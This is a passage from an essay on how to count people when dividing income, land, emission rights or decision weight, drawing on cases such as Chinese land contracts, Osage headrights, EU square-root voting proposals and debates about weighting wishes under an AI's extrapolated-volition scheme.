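Some supporters hoped that fixed plots would reduce births. A policy article in China Daily (2000) proposed land reform as a way to restrain people's desire for children. Births in China did fall, but the government was also fining couples who had more children than it allowed and pressing many women into sterilisation or abortion, so the effect of the land policy would be very hard to separate from the effects of these measures.

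The best evidence comes from Ethiopia, where rural families could once gain land, or make their hold on it more secure, by having more children. Economists compared census data from 1994 and 2007 and estimated that, after a reform ended this, rural women had about one fewer child over their lifetimes. They found no clear effect on urban women, which makes a general fall in births a less likely explanation. Other rural changes during those 13 years could still have affected the result. But the estimated effect is far larger than any in the studies of cash payments, perhaps because poor farming families depend on land for their living.

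Fixed plots also made it safer to leave. The economists John Giles and Ren Mu found that when Chinese villagers expected a reallocation the following year, their chance of migrating out of the county fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a sixth of the usual share of villagers aged 16 to 50 who worked as migrants. Villagers who expect to keep a field also have more reason to improve its soil.

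The drawback is that a household keeps the same amount of land when its size changes. Suppose one couple received land for themselves and four daughters, and another couple received land for themselves and one son. The daughters marry and move to other villages, and the son brings home a wife and has two children. The first household now has six portions of land for two people, and the second has three portions for six. The daughters may have no usable land, because their parents' village is too far away and their husbands' villages have stopped giving land to newcomers.

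In Meitan, someone born just after the trial began is now in their late thirties and has never received a plot. Such people can still farm their parents' land, because the contract belongs to the household. Many have moved to cities, where they earn far more than a small farm would bring in.

Zheng Zhihao and Gao Yang (2017) surveyed farmers in five provinces in 2016. About 16% opposed the ban on reallocation during the current contracts, but 39% opposed extending it beyond them. Opposition was stronger in households where more people had lost out. The ban did not end reallocation. About 16% of households had been through one in the previous five years, and villages with more opponents of the ban were more likely to reallocate. Chen Meiqiu and Liao Cairong (2019) reported that some land lay idle because its holders had died or moved away, while people who wanted to farm had none. They argued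 that villagers should decide for themselves. The government instead plans to extend most contracts for another 30 years when they run out.

Newer shares, in the income from village property, raise the same problem. Many villages near cities earn money from shops, factories and rents. In 2016 the central authorities told villages to divide this income among their members as shares, and encouraged them not to change the shares when households grew or shrank (Han Song, 2022). The Chongming District Government in Shanghai still uses a list of members fixed on 31 December 2013. Its trial rules for sharing out income from 2024 separate current members from people who have died, become civil servants or joined another village's organisation. Heirs can inherit a dead member's shares, and the organisation can buy the shares back if there are no heirs.

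In June 2024 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2024) adopted a law on these village organisations. The law, which took effect in May 2025, requires them to recognise children born to members as members and says that members have equal rights. But if a village has fixed its shares by household, a newborn member doesn't automatically get a new share and may wait decades to inherit part of a grandparent's.

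Inheritance can also move the income out of the village. Ren Yiduo (2025) studied 118 villages and found confusion over who could inherit and how several heirs should divide a share. Ren would let people outside the organisation inherit but limit how much they could hold. Without a limit, a village that divided its income among the people who were members in one particular year could eventually pay much of it to those members' descendants in the cities.

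### Emission rights for countries

Some climate proposals would fix a population figure for each country instead of a list of people. They would limit the world's greenhouse gas emissions and divide the right to emit equally per person. According to lecture notes from the University of Colorado, this would be costly for the United States, which has 4.2% of the world's people but produces nearly 14% of emissions. If governments used each year's population, a country whose population grew faster than the rest of the world's would gain emission rights at other countries' expense.

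The philosopher Peter Singer discussed this problem in *One World* (2002) and suggested basing each country's emissions allowance on its population in a particular year, such as 1990 or the year an agreement took effect. The Global Commons Institute, a campaign group in London, wanted national emissions per head to converge on an equal level. Its plan let negotiators choose a year after which population growth would no longer earn a country more emission rights. In either case, a growing country would have to divide the same allowance among more people, and its neighbours' allowances would not shrink.

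Fixing shares by the population in one year favours older populations over younger ones, which tend to grow more afterwards. Nigeria had about 95 million people in 1990 and has around 240 million now, while Italy has grown by only a few per cent. With a 1990 baseline, each Nigerian alive today would have about 60% of the world average share and each Italian about 150%. Much of Nigeria's growth was already likely in 1990, because nearly half its people were children who would soon have children of their own.

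Singer saw this difficulty and suggested giving each country rights for the population that the United Nations expected it to have at some future date. A country that grew less than expected would have more rights per person, and one that grew more would have fewer. This is fairer to countries with many young people, but only if the forecasts are accurate. Around 2000 the United Nations expected Nigeria to have about 280 million people in 2050, and it now expects about 360 million. Governments would also have a strong reason to argue for high forecasts for themselves.

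Some economists who have modelled a cap on emissions think population growth under it would partly limit itself. More people means lower emissions per head, which reduces incomes, and in their model people with lower incomes have fewer children. The evidence from cash payments makes that last step doubtful. Even in the model, couples have more children than would be best for everyone, because most of the loss from each extra child falls on other people. A fixed national allowance would keep that loss inside the country, but nearly all of it would still fall on the couple's fellow citizens.

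No global agreement has used a population baseline. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set most rich countries' limits relative to their 1990 emissions, and under the 2015 Paris Agreement each country sets its own target. So nobody knows whether a country whose population had far outgrown its baseline would keep to the agreement or, like many younger Alaska Natives, ask for the count to be reopened.

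## Shares divided among each founder's descendants

Under a per-lineage share, everyone alive on a chosen date is a founder and starts with one share, which that founder's descendants divide among themselves for as long as the line lasts. This includes people born after that date, whom a closed list would leave out, but their portions come from their own relatives' portions. A family with many children has the same total as a family with few, so each child gets less. Parents couldn't sell the share or disinherit a child, as they often can with ordinary property.

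### By branch or by head

Inheritance lawyers face a similar choice when someone's children die first and leave grandchildren. They can divide the estate by branch (per stirpes), giving each child's family an equal share, or by head (per capita), giving each grandchild an equal share. For a division by branch, *Section 2-709. Representation; Per Capita at Each Generation* (2015) of the Uniform Probate Code, a model law for American states, creates one equal share for each living child and one for each dead child who left living descendants.

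In an example from a comment printed with *Mass. General Laws c.190B § 2-106*, G outlives three children, who leave three, one and two children of their own. By branch, the only child receives 1/3, the pair 1/6 each, and the three siblings 1/9 each. By head, each of the six receives 1/6. If the three siblings had a fourth, division by branch would give those four 1/12 each and leave their cousins' shares unchanged. Division by head would give every grandchild 1/7, raising the siblings' combined share from 1/2 to 4/7.

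Most people seem to prefer equality between cousins. Massachusetts uses "per capita at each generation", which gives the same amount to every heir who is equally close to the dead person. In a survey of clients' preferences published in 1988 by members of an American association of estate lawyers, 541 of 761 responses favoured this method and 145 favoured division by branch. The public may therefore dislike per-lineage shares. But the clients were thinking about one relative's money, and hardly anyone has another child to get more of a grandparent's estate.

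Dividing by head can still tempt a family to manipulate the count. The same comment gives the example of an estate that goes half to a living son with two children and half to the only child of his dead brother. If the son could refuse his half and have the law treat him as already dead, the three grandchildren would take a third each, and his family would have 2/3 instead of 1/2. The code prevents this by passing a refused share only to the children of the person who refused it.

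In 2003, Susan Gore, an heir to the company that makes Gore-Tex, adopted her former husband to increase her branch's share of a family trust. The trust favoured branches with more grandchildren, and she had fewer children than her siblings. Delaware's courts refused to count him as a grandchild.

### Couples with one child and couples with six

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 founders, and each founder holds one share. Everyone marries within their own group, and parents pass on everything they hold. Every couple in the first group has one child, who inherits 2 shares, while every couple in the second has six children, who inherit 1/3 of a share each.

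| Generation | One child per couple: people | Shares each | Six children per couple: people | Shares each | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Children | 500 | 2 | 3,000 | 1/3 | 6 |
| Grandchildren | 250 | 4 | 9,000 | 1/9 | 36 |
| Great-grandchildren | 125 | 8 | 27,000 | 1/27 | 216 |

Each group holds 1,000 shares in every generation. If each couple has *k* children, each person in generation *n* holds (2/*k*)^*n* shares. Under a rolling count, by contrast, the great-grandchildren in the larger group would hold 99.5% of their generation's total.

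Existing groups differ less than this. At the current birth rates of Haredi and other Jewish women in Israel, the ratio would be about 2.7 after one generation and 20 after three, if everyone married within their own group.

A group's total share could still shrink, because descendants who leave take their shares with them. If 85% of each generation stayed, as among the Amish, the group's total would fall to about 61% of its original size in three generations, however many children its members had. Large families more than make up for such losses under a rolling count, but under a per-lineage rule only converts or people who marry in could do so.

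Another child would bring a couple no extra money from the common pool and would leave less for the children they already have. This gives parents who care about each child's prospects a reason to stop earlier, and some evidence from France suggests that they respond. In 1793 the revolutionary government required parents to divide their property equally among their children. The economists Victor Gay, Paula Gobbi and Marc Goñi compared places where this overturned local custom with places where it changed little, and estimated that it reduced family size by between half a child and one child. They argue that this happened because many parents owned a farm or workshop that was hard to split. An income payment is easy to split, so its effect might be smaller.

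The per-lineage share is much harder to defend as a rule for collective decisions. If an AI weighted people's wishes this way, 125 great-grandchildren in one group would count for as much as 27,000 in the other. Equal weight was attractive because it gave everyone the same reason to accept the result. The 27,000, each counting for 1/27 of a founder, would have very little reason to accept a decision made by lineage.

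### Mixed families, adoption and lines that end

A child whose parents come from different groups would get part of each parent's share. If someone with 2 shares marries someone with 1/3 of a share and they have two children, each child gets 7/6 of a share. Such marriages would narrow the gap between families, but people with large shares would have a reason to marry one another. The Rothschilds often married their cousins in the nineteenth century, partly to keep the bank's fortune together.

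With enough intermarriage, separate lineages disappear. In a simple model studied by the statistician Joseph Chang, people choose partners at random and the population stays the same size. About a fifth of the founders in the model eventually have no living descendants, and everyone alive is descended from all the others. Real populations mix far more slowly, but over many generations a per-lineage share would become an inherited personal holding with little connection to any group that existed at the start.

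The rule would also need to define who counts as a parent. If it followed genetic descent, a sperm donor with 100 children would pass each of them a hundredth of his share. If it followed legal parenthood, those children would inherit from the people who raised them, and the donor's own family would lose nothing. Legal parenthood seems kinder to the children, and it would prevent strangers from claiming a share on the basis of a DNA test.

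Adopted children would presumably join their new parents' line and leave their birth parents'. A couple with six children could then improve one child's prospects by letting childless relatives adopt that child. Adoptions of convenience would be less of a problem than in the Gore case, because a new child would take from the adopter's own children, who could be expected to object. Relatives would also help to catch invented babies, since a false claim on one family's share would take a great deal from a few people. A false claim on a common fund would be spread across so many strangers that none would notice the loss.

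It is harder to decide what should happen to the shares of people who die without children. In Germany, for example, about a fifth of women never have children. If their shares go to their closest relatives, each group's total stays roughly the same. If the shares return to a common fund that pays out by head, having more children increases a group's total again. Suppose the group with large families has grown from 1,000 to 3,000 people, the other has shrunk to 500, and a fifth of each group's 1,000 shares return to the fund. The larger group would receive 343 of the 400 returned shares and the smaller group 57. The larger group's part of the total would rise from 50% to 57% in one generation.

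### Who should provide for a new person

Hardin's argument from incentives depends on people having children because others will pay. Some philosophers argue that making others pay would be unfair even if it had no effect on births. Olsaretti (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, noted that most of the few political philosophers who had considered the question wanted parents to bear many or most of the costs of their children.

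Eric Rakowski gave the best-known statement of this view, which Elford (2023) quotes in *Fairness, Costs, and Procreative Justice*. Rakowski wrote, "Babies are not brought by storks whose whims are beyond our control," and asked what right two people have to reduce everyone else's share by having a child. Paula Casal and Andrew Williams similarly argue that people should be free to enlarge their families, but that their children's shares should ideally come out of the parents' own.

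Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne illustrated the point with a numerical example, which Olsaretti uses to compare the options in *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*. Two people divide 60 units equally. If one of them uses up 20 units, that person can't demand half of the remaining 40, because each person's right was to an equal share at the start. Steiner and Vallentyne think the same applies if that person creates a third claimant instead.

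Suppose one of the two has a child, who later has a child. For simplicity, each child has one parent. The first and last rows of the table follow Olsaretti's figures, and the middle row shows a per-lineage share that the family's living members divide equally.

| Rule | Non-parent | Parent | Child | Grandchild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares equally | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Per-lineage share | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
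| Each parent provides a full share | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Under equal sharing, the non-parent loses half of their share because of two decisions by other people. The other two rules protect the non-parent's share, but they differ in who gets less. If parents must provide for their children, the newest person gets a full share and the parents have nothing left. Under a per-lineage rule, the grandchild gets a third of what the non-parent has.

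In *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, Vallentyne (2002) made an argument similar to the Dr. Evil story, which appeared eight years later. If parents had no duty to cover the cost of their children's equal claims, someone could clone millions of people whose lives were barely worth living. Everyone else would then have to give up resources to bring the clones closer to equality, until the whole population was poor. He argued that nobody can have a right to do this, so parents must owe something to the people whose shares they reduce.

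None of this requires a limit on population. Bruce Ackerman imagined a million people on a spaceship, heading for a world with a million grains of an all-purpose resource called manna. He wrote that they may have two million children if they invest enough to have at least two million grains ready when the children grow up.

John Rawls applied a similar idea to whole countries. In his example, two peoples begin with the same wealth and population. One encourages women to take paid work, has small families and grows rich, while the other has large families and stays poorer. Rawls thought it would be unjust to make the first compensate the second. That would support fixed totals for groups. But a child born in the poorer country did not choose its family policy, and Olsaretti points out that an argument about what peoples owe each other does not settle what individuals owe each other.

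### The case for sharing the cost

The usual reply is that children also benefit people who have none, because children grow up to pay taxes, staff hospitals and support the old. In *Children as Public Goods?*, Olsaretti (2013) saw some merit in treating children as a good that nobody can be prevented from enjoying, but preferred an argument based on institutions. A state pension paid to everyone spreads the benefits of children across the population, so it may be unfair to leave the costs with parents.

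One objection is that people can't normally force a benefit on their neighbours and then charge them for it. Tomlin (2015), in *Should Kids Pay Their Own Way?*, compares having a child with breeding a pet dog, which nobody would expect the neighbours to help feed. The comparison leaves out that children, unlike dogs, grow up to pay into pensions. But even if non-parents should contribute, that doesn't settle how much. According to Shields (2025), in *Children as Public Goods*, political theorists had until then discussed only who should share the cost.

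Charging parents too much could also be inefficient. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2012) show, in a model of several generations, that parents who pay to raise children but have no claim on their later earnings will have fewer children than would be efficient. All these arguments depend on children growing up to produce more than they take. If AI systems did most of the work, an extra person would add little to output but would still receive a full share of it. The pool would be much more like Steiner and Vallentyne's 60 units, and the economic case for sharing the cost of children would be weaker than it is today. People might still value having young people around, but a dividend formula can't easily account for that.

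Another reply challenges the idea that non-parents lose something that was theirs. Rakowski says they must settle for less than their fair shares. Olsaretti (2017) objected in *Children as negative externalities?* that this assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Perhaps a fair share was always an equal share among however many people there turned out to be.

Elford argues that someone can lose through another person's choice without any unfairness. He imagines two neighbours, a jazz fan and a country music fan, who can hear each other's records. If only the jazz fan plays music, the country fan is worse off through no choice of her own, but she was equally free to play her records. Likewise, people without children can't complain of inequality if they had the same opportunity to have children. Under a per-capita rule, parents also receive no larger share than anyone else, because the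 extra share belongs to the child. Elford accepts that there may be other reasons to make parents pay.

His argument depends on people having the opportunity to respond to the rule by having more children. Many people lack it, including anyone who is infertile or was 60 when the rule began. He admits that real opportunities to have children are far from equal. The argument also doesn't cover a group that had small families because its government demanded them.

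The most serious objection to per-lineage shares is that they leave children worse off for having more brothers and sisters, which no child chooses. Egalitarians who hold people responsible for their choices also think it unfair for people to be worse off through bad luck, such as being born sixth. Vallentyne says the cost of a child's equal claim should fall on the parents or on other people, never on the child. So the philosophers who supply the best argument against making strangers pay would also reject per-lineage shares, because they take the money from the person least responsible.

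Tomlin suggests that children could pay for part of their own upbringing once they grow up, because they benefited most from it. Even this argument gives no reason to charge them for their siblings' upbringing, which mainly benefited the siblings.

Vallentyne thinks every adult has some duty to bring others closer to equality, and that children have the same claim to this help as adults. A claim against parents alone would do little for a child whose parents have almost nothing. In the worked example, someone born with 1/27 of a share is poor partly because of what their great-grandparents decided. The smaller share would also make it harder for them to support a family. Campbell, Kolk and Mosquera (2022), in *Universal procreation rights and future generations*, suggest treating the opportunity to have children as a limited resource that one generation can deplete, leaving less for the next.

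### Charging the parents and paying every child

One compromise is to give each child a full share, taken from the parents' own shares. People outside the family would lose nothing, and a sixth child would start life with as much as an only child. This can work for slightly larger families, but as the number of children grows, the parents soon don't have enough to give each child a full share.

In the earlier example, each person receives a dividend of $10,000 a year. A couple's first two children replace them, so in the long run they don't add to the number of claimants. A third child who lives to 80 will collect $800,000. If the parents are 30 and also live to 80, they will receive another $1 million between them. They could cover a third child by giving up four-fifths of that for the rest of their lives, but they couldn't cover a fourth as well. Six children would cost $3.2 million more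 than two, over three times what the parents have left to receive.

Even $800,000 is too low. If the third child and a spouse have two children, the population stays one person larger after the third child dies, and somebody has to provide for that person as well.

The charge would remove any financial reason for a couple to have a child. But it could recover only part of the cost of a very large family, so the group would still gain share at other people's expense. Olsaretti concludes that, when resources are scarce, the philosophers' view implies that parents who could not pay for a child's full share would have a duty of justice not to have the child. She thinks the view is ultimately indefensible, and a government that tried to enforce it would have to treat pregnant women in ways that few of the view's defenders would accept.

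Vallentyne considers a milder objection, that charges hurt poor parents most. He answers that people who became poor through their own choices have no complaint, and that people who started out poor should already have received help. An equal dividend would make the second point more plausible, since everyone would start with some income. But his answer concerns what the parents deserve, and the charges also affect their children. If the parents lose their dividends and spend the child's on rent and food, the child has not really had an equal start. If the child's money is held until adulthood, the family may be short of money for 18 years.

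One way to raise more money is to spread the cost over all parents through a form of insurance, as Matthew Clayton has suggested. This would pay for the sixth child, but parents with one child would be helping to pay for parents with six, which is a milder version of the original complaint. A very rich person could pay for 100 children at $800,000 each, or $80 million in total, without shrinking any stranger's dividend.

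Parents could not be charged in a comparable way for diluting other people's weight in decisions. They could compensate others only by giving up some of their own weight, and by the table's arithmetic, a parent of one child would then have none left. Few people who favor equal weight would accept that. For income, a moderate charge on third and later children would partly address each side's concern, with everyone sharing whatever the parents couldn't pay.

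### The Osage headrights

The Osage, a Native American people in Oklahoma, have had something close to per-lineage shares for 120 years. They had bought their reservation, so earlier laws dividing tribal land into private plots did not apply to them, according to an Osage Nation fact sheet. Congress divided the reservation in *For the division of the lands and funds of the Osage Indians* (1906), on unusual terms that Osage leaders had negotiated. Each member received several hundred acres, but the oil, gas and other minerals underneath stayed in common ownership. Each member also received a headright, which the Osage Nation's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines as a right to a quarterly payment from the minerals.

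The roll was based on the membership on 1 January 1906 but, according to *Kenny v. Miles*, an Oklahoma inheritance case, also included children born to members up to July 1907. Congress passed the act in June 1906, so a couple who learned of it soon enough could still have conceived a child who qualified. With so few families, it would be hard to tell whether any did. The final roll had 2,229 people with one headright each. Anyone born later could get a headright, or part of one, only from someone who already had it.

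In 1923, during the oil boom that followed, the Osage received more than $30 million, or about $13,500 per headright, many times what an ordinary American worker earned. The government decided that many Osages could not manage their own money, and local courts put them under white guardians, some of whom stole from them.

Because headrights passed to heirs, a few people could gain a fortune from a particular death. Mollie Burkhart, an Osage woman, lost most of her family. Someone shot her sister Anna Brown in 1921, and her mother died two months later, probably from poison. In 1923 a bomb killed another sister, Rita Smith, along with Rita's husband and their servant. Mollie was inheriting the family's headrights, and her white husband, Ernest, was the nephew of a powerful rancher named William Hale. Ernest pleaded guilty to his part in the bombing, and a jury convicted Hale of arranging the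 murder of one of Mollie's cousins. Investigators at the time counted about two dozen suspicious deaths among the Osage, and historians believe there were many more.

This danger is greater when shares are inherited than when the survivors on a list divide each dead person's share. On a list of 2,229 people, each survivor would have gained about $6 a year from a death, too little to motivate a bombing. A large inheritance from a relative is a much stronger motive. In 1925 Congress barred people without Native ancestry from inheriting the headrights of Osages who were at least half Native.

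By then many headrights had already left the tribe through marriage, wills and sales. According to the website Osage Culture, about 26% of them, or roughly 580, now belong to non-Osages. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Non-Osage Headright Holders* (2022) lists the University of Texas with 2.75 headrights, a Tulsa animal charity with 0.64 and the Archbishop of New York with 0.30769 (four-thirteenths). Clary reported for the Native news service ICT that the government kept the owners' names secret until 2009, when a newspaper in Pawhuska, the Osage capital, published the names of the institutions. A 1984 law gives Osage heirs, then other Osages, and then the tribal council the first chance to buy certain headrights. In 2021 the council that manages the minerals voted to ask Congress to let non-Osages give or sell their headrights back.

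For most of the twentieth century, federal rules also limited voting in tribal elections to adult members who owned part of a headright, and weighted each vote by the voter's holding. An Osage who had inherited a quarter of a headright had a quarter of a vote, and one whose parents were both alive usually had none. In practice, this weighted votes by lineage. People in large families had smaller votes, as well as smaller incomes, because their headrights were split among more heirs.

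Osages without headrights spent decades trying to change this. In the 1990s a court-ordered reform gave all adult descendants a vote, but an appeals court overturned it in 1997. Congress passed a law in 2004 confirming that the Osage could decide their own membership and form of government. Two years later they voted for a constitution that made every descendant of someone on the 1906 roll eligible for membership and gave each adult member an equal vote.

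The income is still divided according to headrights, and Osage headright owners elect the separate council that manages the minerals. So the Osage replaced inherited voting weights with equal ones but kept inherited shares of the money. The 2004 law protected existing headrights, so voters could not have redistributed the income even if most had wanted to. People may well tolerate unequal incomes more easily than unequal votes, but this case doesn't show that they do.

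### Land with hundreds of owners

On most other tribes' land, the owners of small inherited shares have to act together. Starting in 1887, the United States divided many reservations into individual plots, commonly of 160 acres or less, and held them in trust so the owners could not freely sell them. When an owner died without a will, the heirs usually received fractions of the whole plot instead of separate pieces, and their own heirs divided those fractions again.

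In a 1987 case, the Supreme Court described a 40-acre plot that had 439 owners, was worth $8,000 and earned $1,080 a year in rent. Two-thirds of the owners received less than a dollar a year, and the smallest share earned one cent every 177 years. The government spent an estimated $17,560 a year on the paperwork. Owners of such plots often couldn't agree on a lease or a building, so hundreds of people got very little from land that might have supported one family.

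The system was hard to repair once people owned these fractions. In 1983 Congress ordered that the smallest ones go to the tribe when their owners died. The Supreme Court struck down the law in 1987 because it took away, without compensation, people's right to leave property to their families. Since June 2006, under a 2004 law, a very small fraction whose owner dies without a will has usually gone to a single heir, often the oldest child. This keeps the fraction from being divided further, but the other children get no part of it.

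The most expensive remedy came from a lawsuit by Elouise Cobell, a Blackfeet banker, over the government's mismanagement of the money it held for Native landowners. The settlement included $1.9 billion to buy fractions from willing owners and transfer them to the tribes. When the programme ended in 2022, the government had spent about $1.7 billion and bought the equivalent of nearly three million acres. Many fractions remain, and each death without a will can create more.

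An AI dividend would avoid most of these difficulties. A computer can pay someone 1/27 of a share as easily as a whole one, and the recipients would not have to agree on how to use a field. The payments would still be very unequal. If a founder's share paid $10,000 a year, a great-grandchild in the group with six children per couple would receive about $370, while one in the group with a single child per couple would receive $80,000.

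## Group quotas, diminishing weights and shares held in trust

Per-lineage shares protect strangers from other people's births, but they leave the children of large families with very little. Some alternatives limit how much a group can gain by growing, and others keep a child's share away from the parents. Each weakens a reason to have more children, but most also give people a reason to do something else, such as splitting a group in two or switching groups.

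### Set fractions for named groups

A group quota gives each named group a fixed fraction of the total, however many members it has. Lebanon divides its parliamentary seats this way. If two groups each hold half, a birth in one takes nothing from the other, so neither group's leaders gain by calling for more children. A couple could still gain if their group divided its half equally among its members and they controlled their child's share, but that gain would come from others in their own group.

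Group quotas require someone to decide which groups count. Under the 1995 peace agreement, Bosnia has a presidency of one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb, and each of these peoples has five seats in one chamber of parliament. In the 2013 census, Bosniaks were about 50% of the population and Croats about 15%, so Croats have more than three times as many seats per person in that chamber. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not run for the presidency. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that this was discrimination, but ten years later Bosnia had not changed the rule.

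Quotas also give people a reason to vote in another group's contest. In the part of Bosnia where most Bosniaks and Croats live, voters can choose either the Bosniak or the Croat race for the presidency. Željko Komšić won the Croat seat four times between 2006 and 2022, and Croat nationalist parties complain that Bosniak voters elected him. A larger group can spare more voters for another group's race, so births could still bring it some influence.

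A group can gain even more by splitting. Suppose three groups each hold a third of the total, and one persuades the others to recognise its two branches as separate groups with equal quotas. Its combined share would rise from a third to half without any births.

A quota can also fall far behind the population. New Zealand created four parliamentary seats for Māori voters in 1867 and kept the number at four until the 1990s, while the Māori population grew from about 50,000 to more than 400,000. The number of seats now depends partly on how many Māori choose to join a separate electoral roll, and it has been seven since 2002. Campaigners who want more seats can therefore sign up adults, which is much quicker than waiting for births.

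In *Tradeable CO2 Emission Permits*, Kverndok (1995) discusses a principle that counts against quotas. Ethical individualism, a term he takes from the philosopher Jon Elster, holds that justice concerns individuals and that only information about individuals should affect the result. A rule violates this principle if sorting the same people into different groups would change its result, even though nobody's situation had changed.

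Quotas seem to fail this test. If a group of 100 people and a group of 300 each get half the total to divide equally among their members, each member of the small group gets 0.5% and each member of the large one about 0.17%. Moving someone from the large group's list to the small one's would almost triple that person's share, though nothing else about the person had changed. Kverndok mentions the possible defence that group averages might represent individuals' interests best. That is plausible for a minority whose members all need schools in their own language, but an AI that could consult each person separately would have little need for averages.

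### Weights that grow more slowly than numbers

A milder rule gives larger groups more weight, but less than in proportion to their size. The best-known version comes from Lionel Penrose, a British scientist who proposed in 1946 that each country's voting power in a world assembly should be proportional to the square root of its population. A country with 100 times as many people as another would have ten times the power.

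In *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond*, Kirsch (2007) explains the rule in terms of the margin between the two sides in each state. Each state's delegate casts all of the state's weight for whichever side has a majority there. If 51 people are in favour and 49 are against, the delegate in effect speaks only for the margin of two, because the other votes cancel out. Kirsch proves that the council's vote comes closest to the popular vote, on average, when each state's weight equals its expected margin.

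If voters decide independently and are equally likely to say yes or no, the average margin is about 80 votes in a state of 10,000 voters and about 800 in a state of one million. The margin grows with the square root of the number of voters, so large states have relatively close votes and their delegates speak for a smaller fraction of their people.

The result changes if voters influence one another or share a common outlook, such as a religion. Suppose a shared opinion typically produces a 60–40 split in both states. The margins are then about 2,000 and 200,000, so the fair weights are proportional to population. If shared opinion weakens as states get larger, the fair weights can lie anywhere between these two cases. Groups that raise most of their children to agree with them are the most likely to gain from births, and Penrose's argument doesn't justify reducing their weight. The argument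 also depends on delegates who vote in blocks, which CEV doesn't need.

In 2007 Poland proposed square-root weights for the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states vote. *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) says the aim was to give every citizen the same influence on the Council's decisions. Sweden had pushed for a similar rule in 2000, according to *Poland's square root-ness* on VoxEU. Jarosław Kaczyński, Poland's prime minister, also argued that his country would have had 66 million people if not for the Second World War, in effect asking for weight on behalf of people who had never been born. The other governments refused, and most Council decisions now need the support of 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population.

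Századvég's *Proposal for reforming voting rules in the Council of the European Union* (2021) revived the idea of square-root weights in Hungary. It warned that countries in the region would lose several per cent of their influence in the coming decades because of population trends. Square-root weights would halve the effect of a given percentage fall in population on a country's weight, which would explain their appeal to countries that expect to shrink.

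The European Parliament uses a looser rule called degressive proportionality, under which a more populous state is entitled to more seats, but each of its members represents more people (European Council, 2023). Every state has between six and 96 seats. *Degressive Representation of Member States in the European Parliament 2019–2024* (Pukelsheim and Grimmett, 2018) describes this as a political bargain in which large states accept too few seats so that small ones can have more. Germany already has 96, so it could not gain a seat however many children Germans had. For states between the two limits, seats depend on negotiation as well as population, so a government could not be sure that extra births would ever win it another seat. The European Council has asked the Parliament to propose a permanent method by the end of 2026.

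Rules of this kind reward groups for splitting. If a group's weight equals the square root of its size, a group of 100 has a weight of 10. Doubling to 200 raises its weight to about 14.1, a gain of 41%. Splitting the original 100 into two groups of 50 produces the same gain, because each has a weight of about 7.1. The Amish need about 20 years to double, but they could split much faster. If a group of 100 split into 100 groups of one, their combined weight would be 100, and if every group did this, each person would again have equal weight.

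The figures in *Impact of Western Balkan Accession on the European Parliament* (Subotić and Dimitrov, 2026) show how many more seats a population can get when it is divided among several countries. Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia have 6.1 million people and 27 seats between them, while Bulgaria has 6.4 million people and 17 seats. The countries that once made up Yugoslavia would have 72 seats for about 20 million people if all of them were in the EU, counting the paper's projections for the five that have not yet joined. Romania has 33 seats for about 19 million. Yugoslavia did not break up to gain seats, and a region that left its country today would need every member state's consent to join the EU, but a religious group could divide much more easily.

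Square-root weights can make each birth add more to a small group's share than it would under equal weight. Suppose one group has 100 people and the other 9,900 people form a single group. Under equal weight, the small group has 1% of the total, and one more birth adds about 0.01 percentage points. Under square-root weights, it starts with about 9%, and one more birth adds about 0.04 points. A group with half the population would gain only half as much from a birth as under equal weight. With two groups, a birth adds the same amount under either system when the group has about a tenth of the population. In most places, the groups that have kept up large families for longest are well below that size.

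### Less weight for people who agree

In the discussion of Dr. Evil, one participant suggested giving each person more weight the more they differed from the minds the AI had already scanned. The trillion copies would then count for little more than one person. The same rule would reduce the gain from births in a close-knit group, because ten children who wanted exactly what their parents wanted would add almost nothing.

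Another participant asked what an election would look like under such a rule. Each party would in effect have one vote, so followers of Time Cube, a website that claimed every day is really four days at once, would have almost as much influence as the Democrats. In an extreme version, if 90 people out of 100 agree completely and the other ten each have a view of their own, the 90 would count as one voice out of eleven, or about 9%. That seems a serious drawback to accept in order to keep out Dr. Evil, especially in CEV, which is supposed to act where people agree.

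It would also reward parents for raising children who differed from them in ways that didn't weaken the cause. A family could raise ten children who had very unusual tastes in music and architecture but all wanted the same law. Faking such tastes wouldn't work if the AI could tell what people really wanted, but these differences would be real. Someone would have to decide which differences counted, and that decision could matter more than the number of births.

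Another suggestion in the discussion was to weight people by their hours of unique experience. A newborn would have almost no weight, so nobody could gain much from births just before a one-off count. But a 60-year-old would have about three times the weight of a 20-year-old, which would favour groups with few children merely because their members are older.

Arbital's proposal instead depends on how strongly people care. In its example, an animal-rights activist shouldn't need to take control of CEV to protect animals, because most people would gain little from hurting them and a small, strongly opposed minority could prevent it. A minority that can already protect what it cares about most has less to gain from growing. But it would gain more from each child it raised to care intensely about one thing, so the rule could encourage fanaticism.

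### Counting only adults

Under an adult-only count, a child has no share until reaching a set age. Michael Grubb, a British energy researcher, suggested this for emission rights in 1989, to avoid rewarding countries for population growth. *The natalist bias of pollution control* (de la Croix and Gosseries, 2012) quotes a summary of other options, including using population figures from a fixed number of years earlier and reducing the allowances of countries whose populations grow quickly. Reducing allowances could turn the reward for births into a penalty, but the penalty would fall on everyone in the country, whether or not they had children.

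De la Croix and Gosseries think the incentive Grubb wanted to remove is probably negligible, because more people would usually cost a country more than the extra emission rights were worth. They worry more that the limit on emissions itself makes paid work less rewarding, so people may spend more of their time raising children. Changing how officials count people would not prevent that.

An adult-only count would remove most of a parent's financial reason to have a child, since the money would start only when the child was an adult and could spend it. It would mainly delay a group's gain in weight. The group that doubled every 20 years took about 133 years to go from 1% of the population to half. If everyone lived to 80 and the rest of the population stayed the same size, about half of the growing group would be adults, compared with 78% of everyone else. The group would need only about 12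 more years to become half of all adults.

The rule works much better with a one-off count. If the count happened less than 18 years after its announcement, nobody could affect it by having a child. But the count would leave out about 2.4 billion children already alive, most of whom would live for decades under whatever the adults' extrapolated wishes produced.

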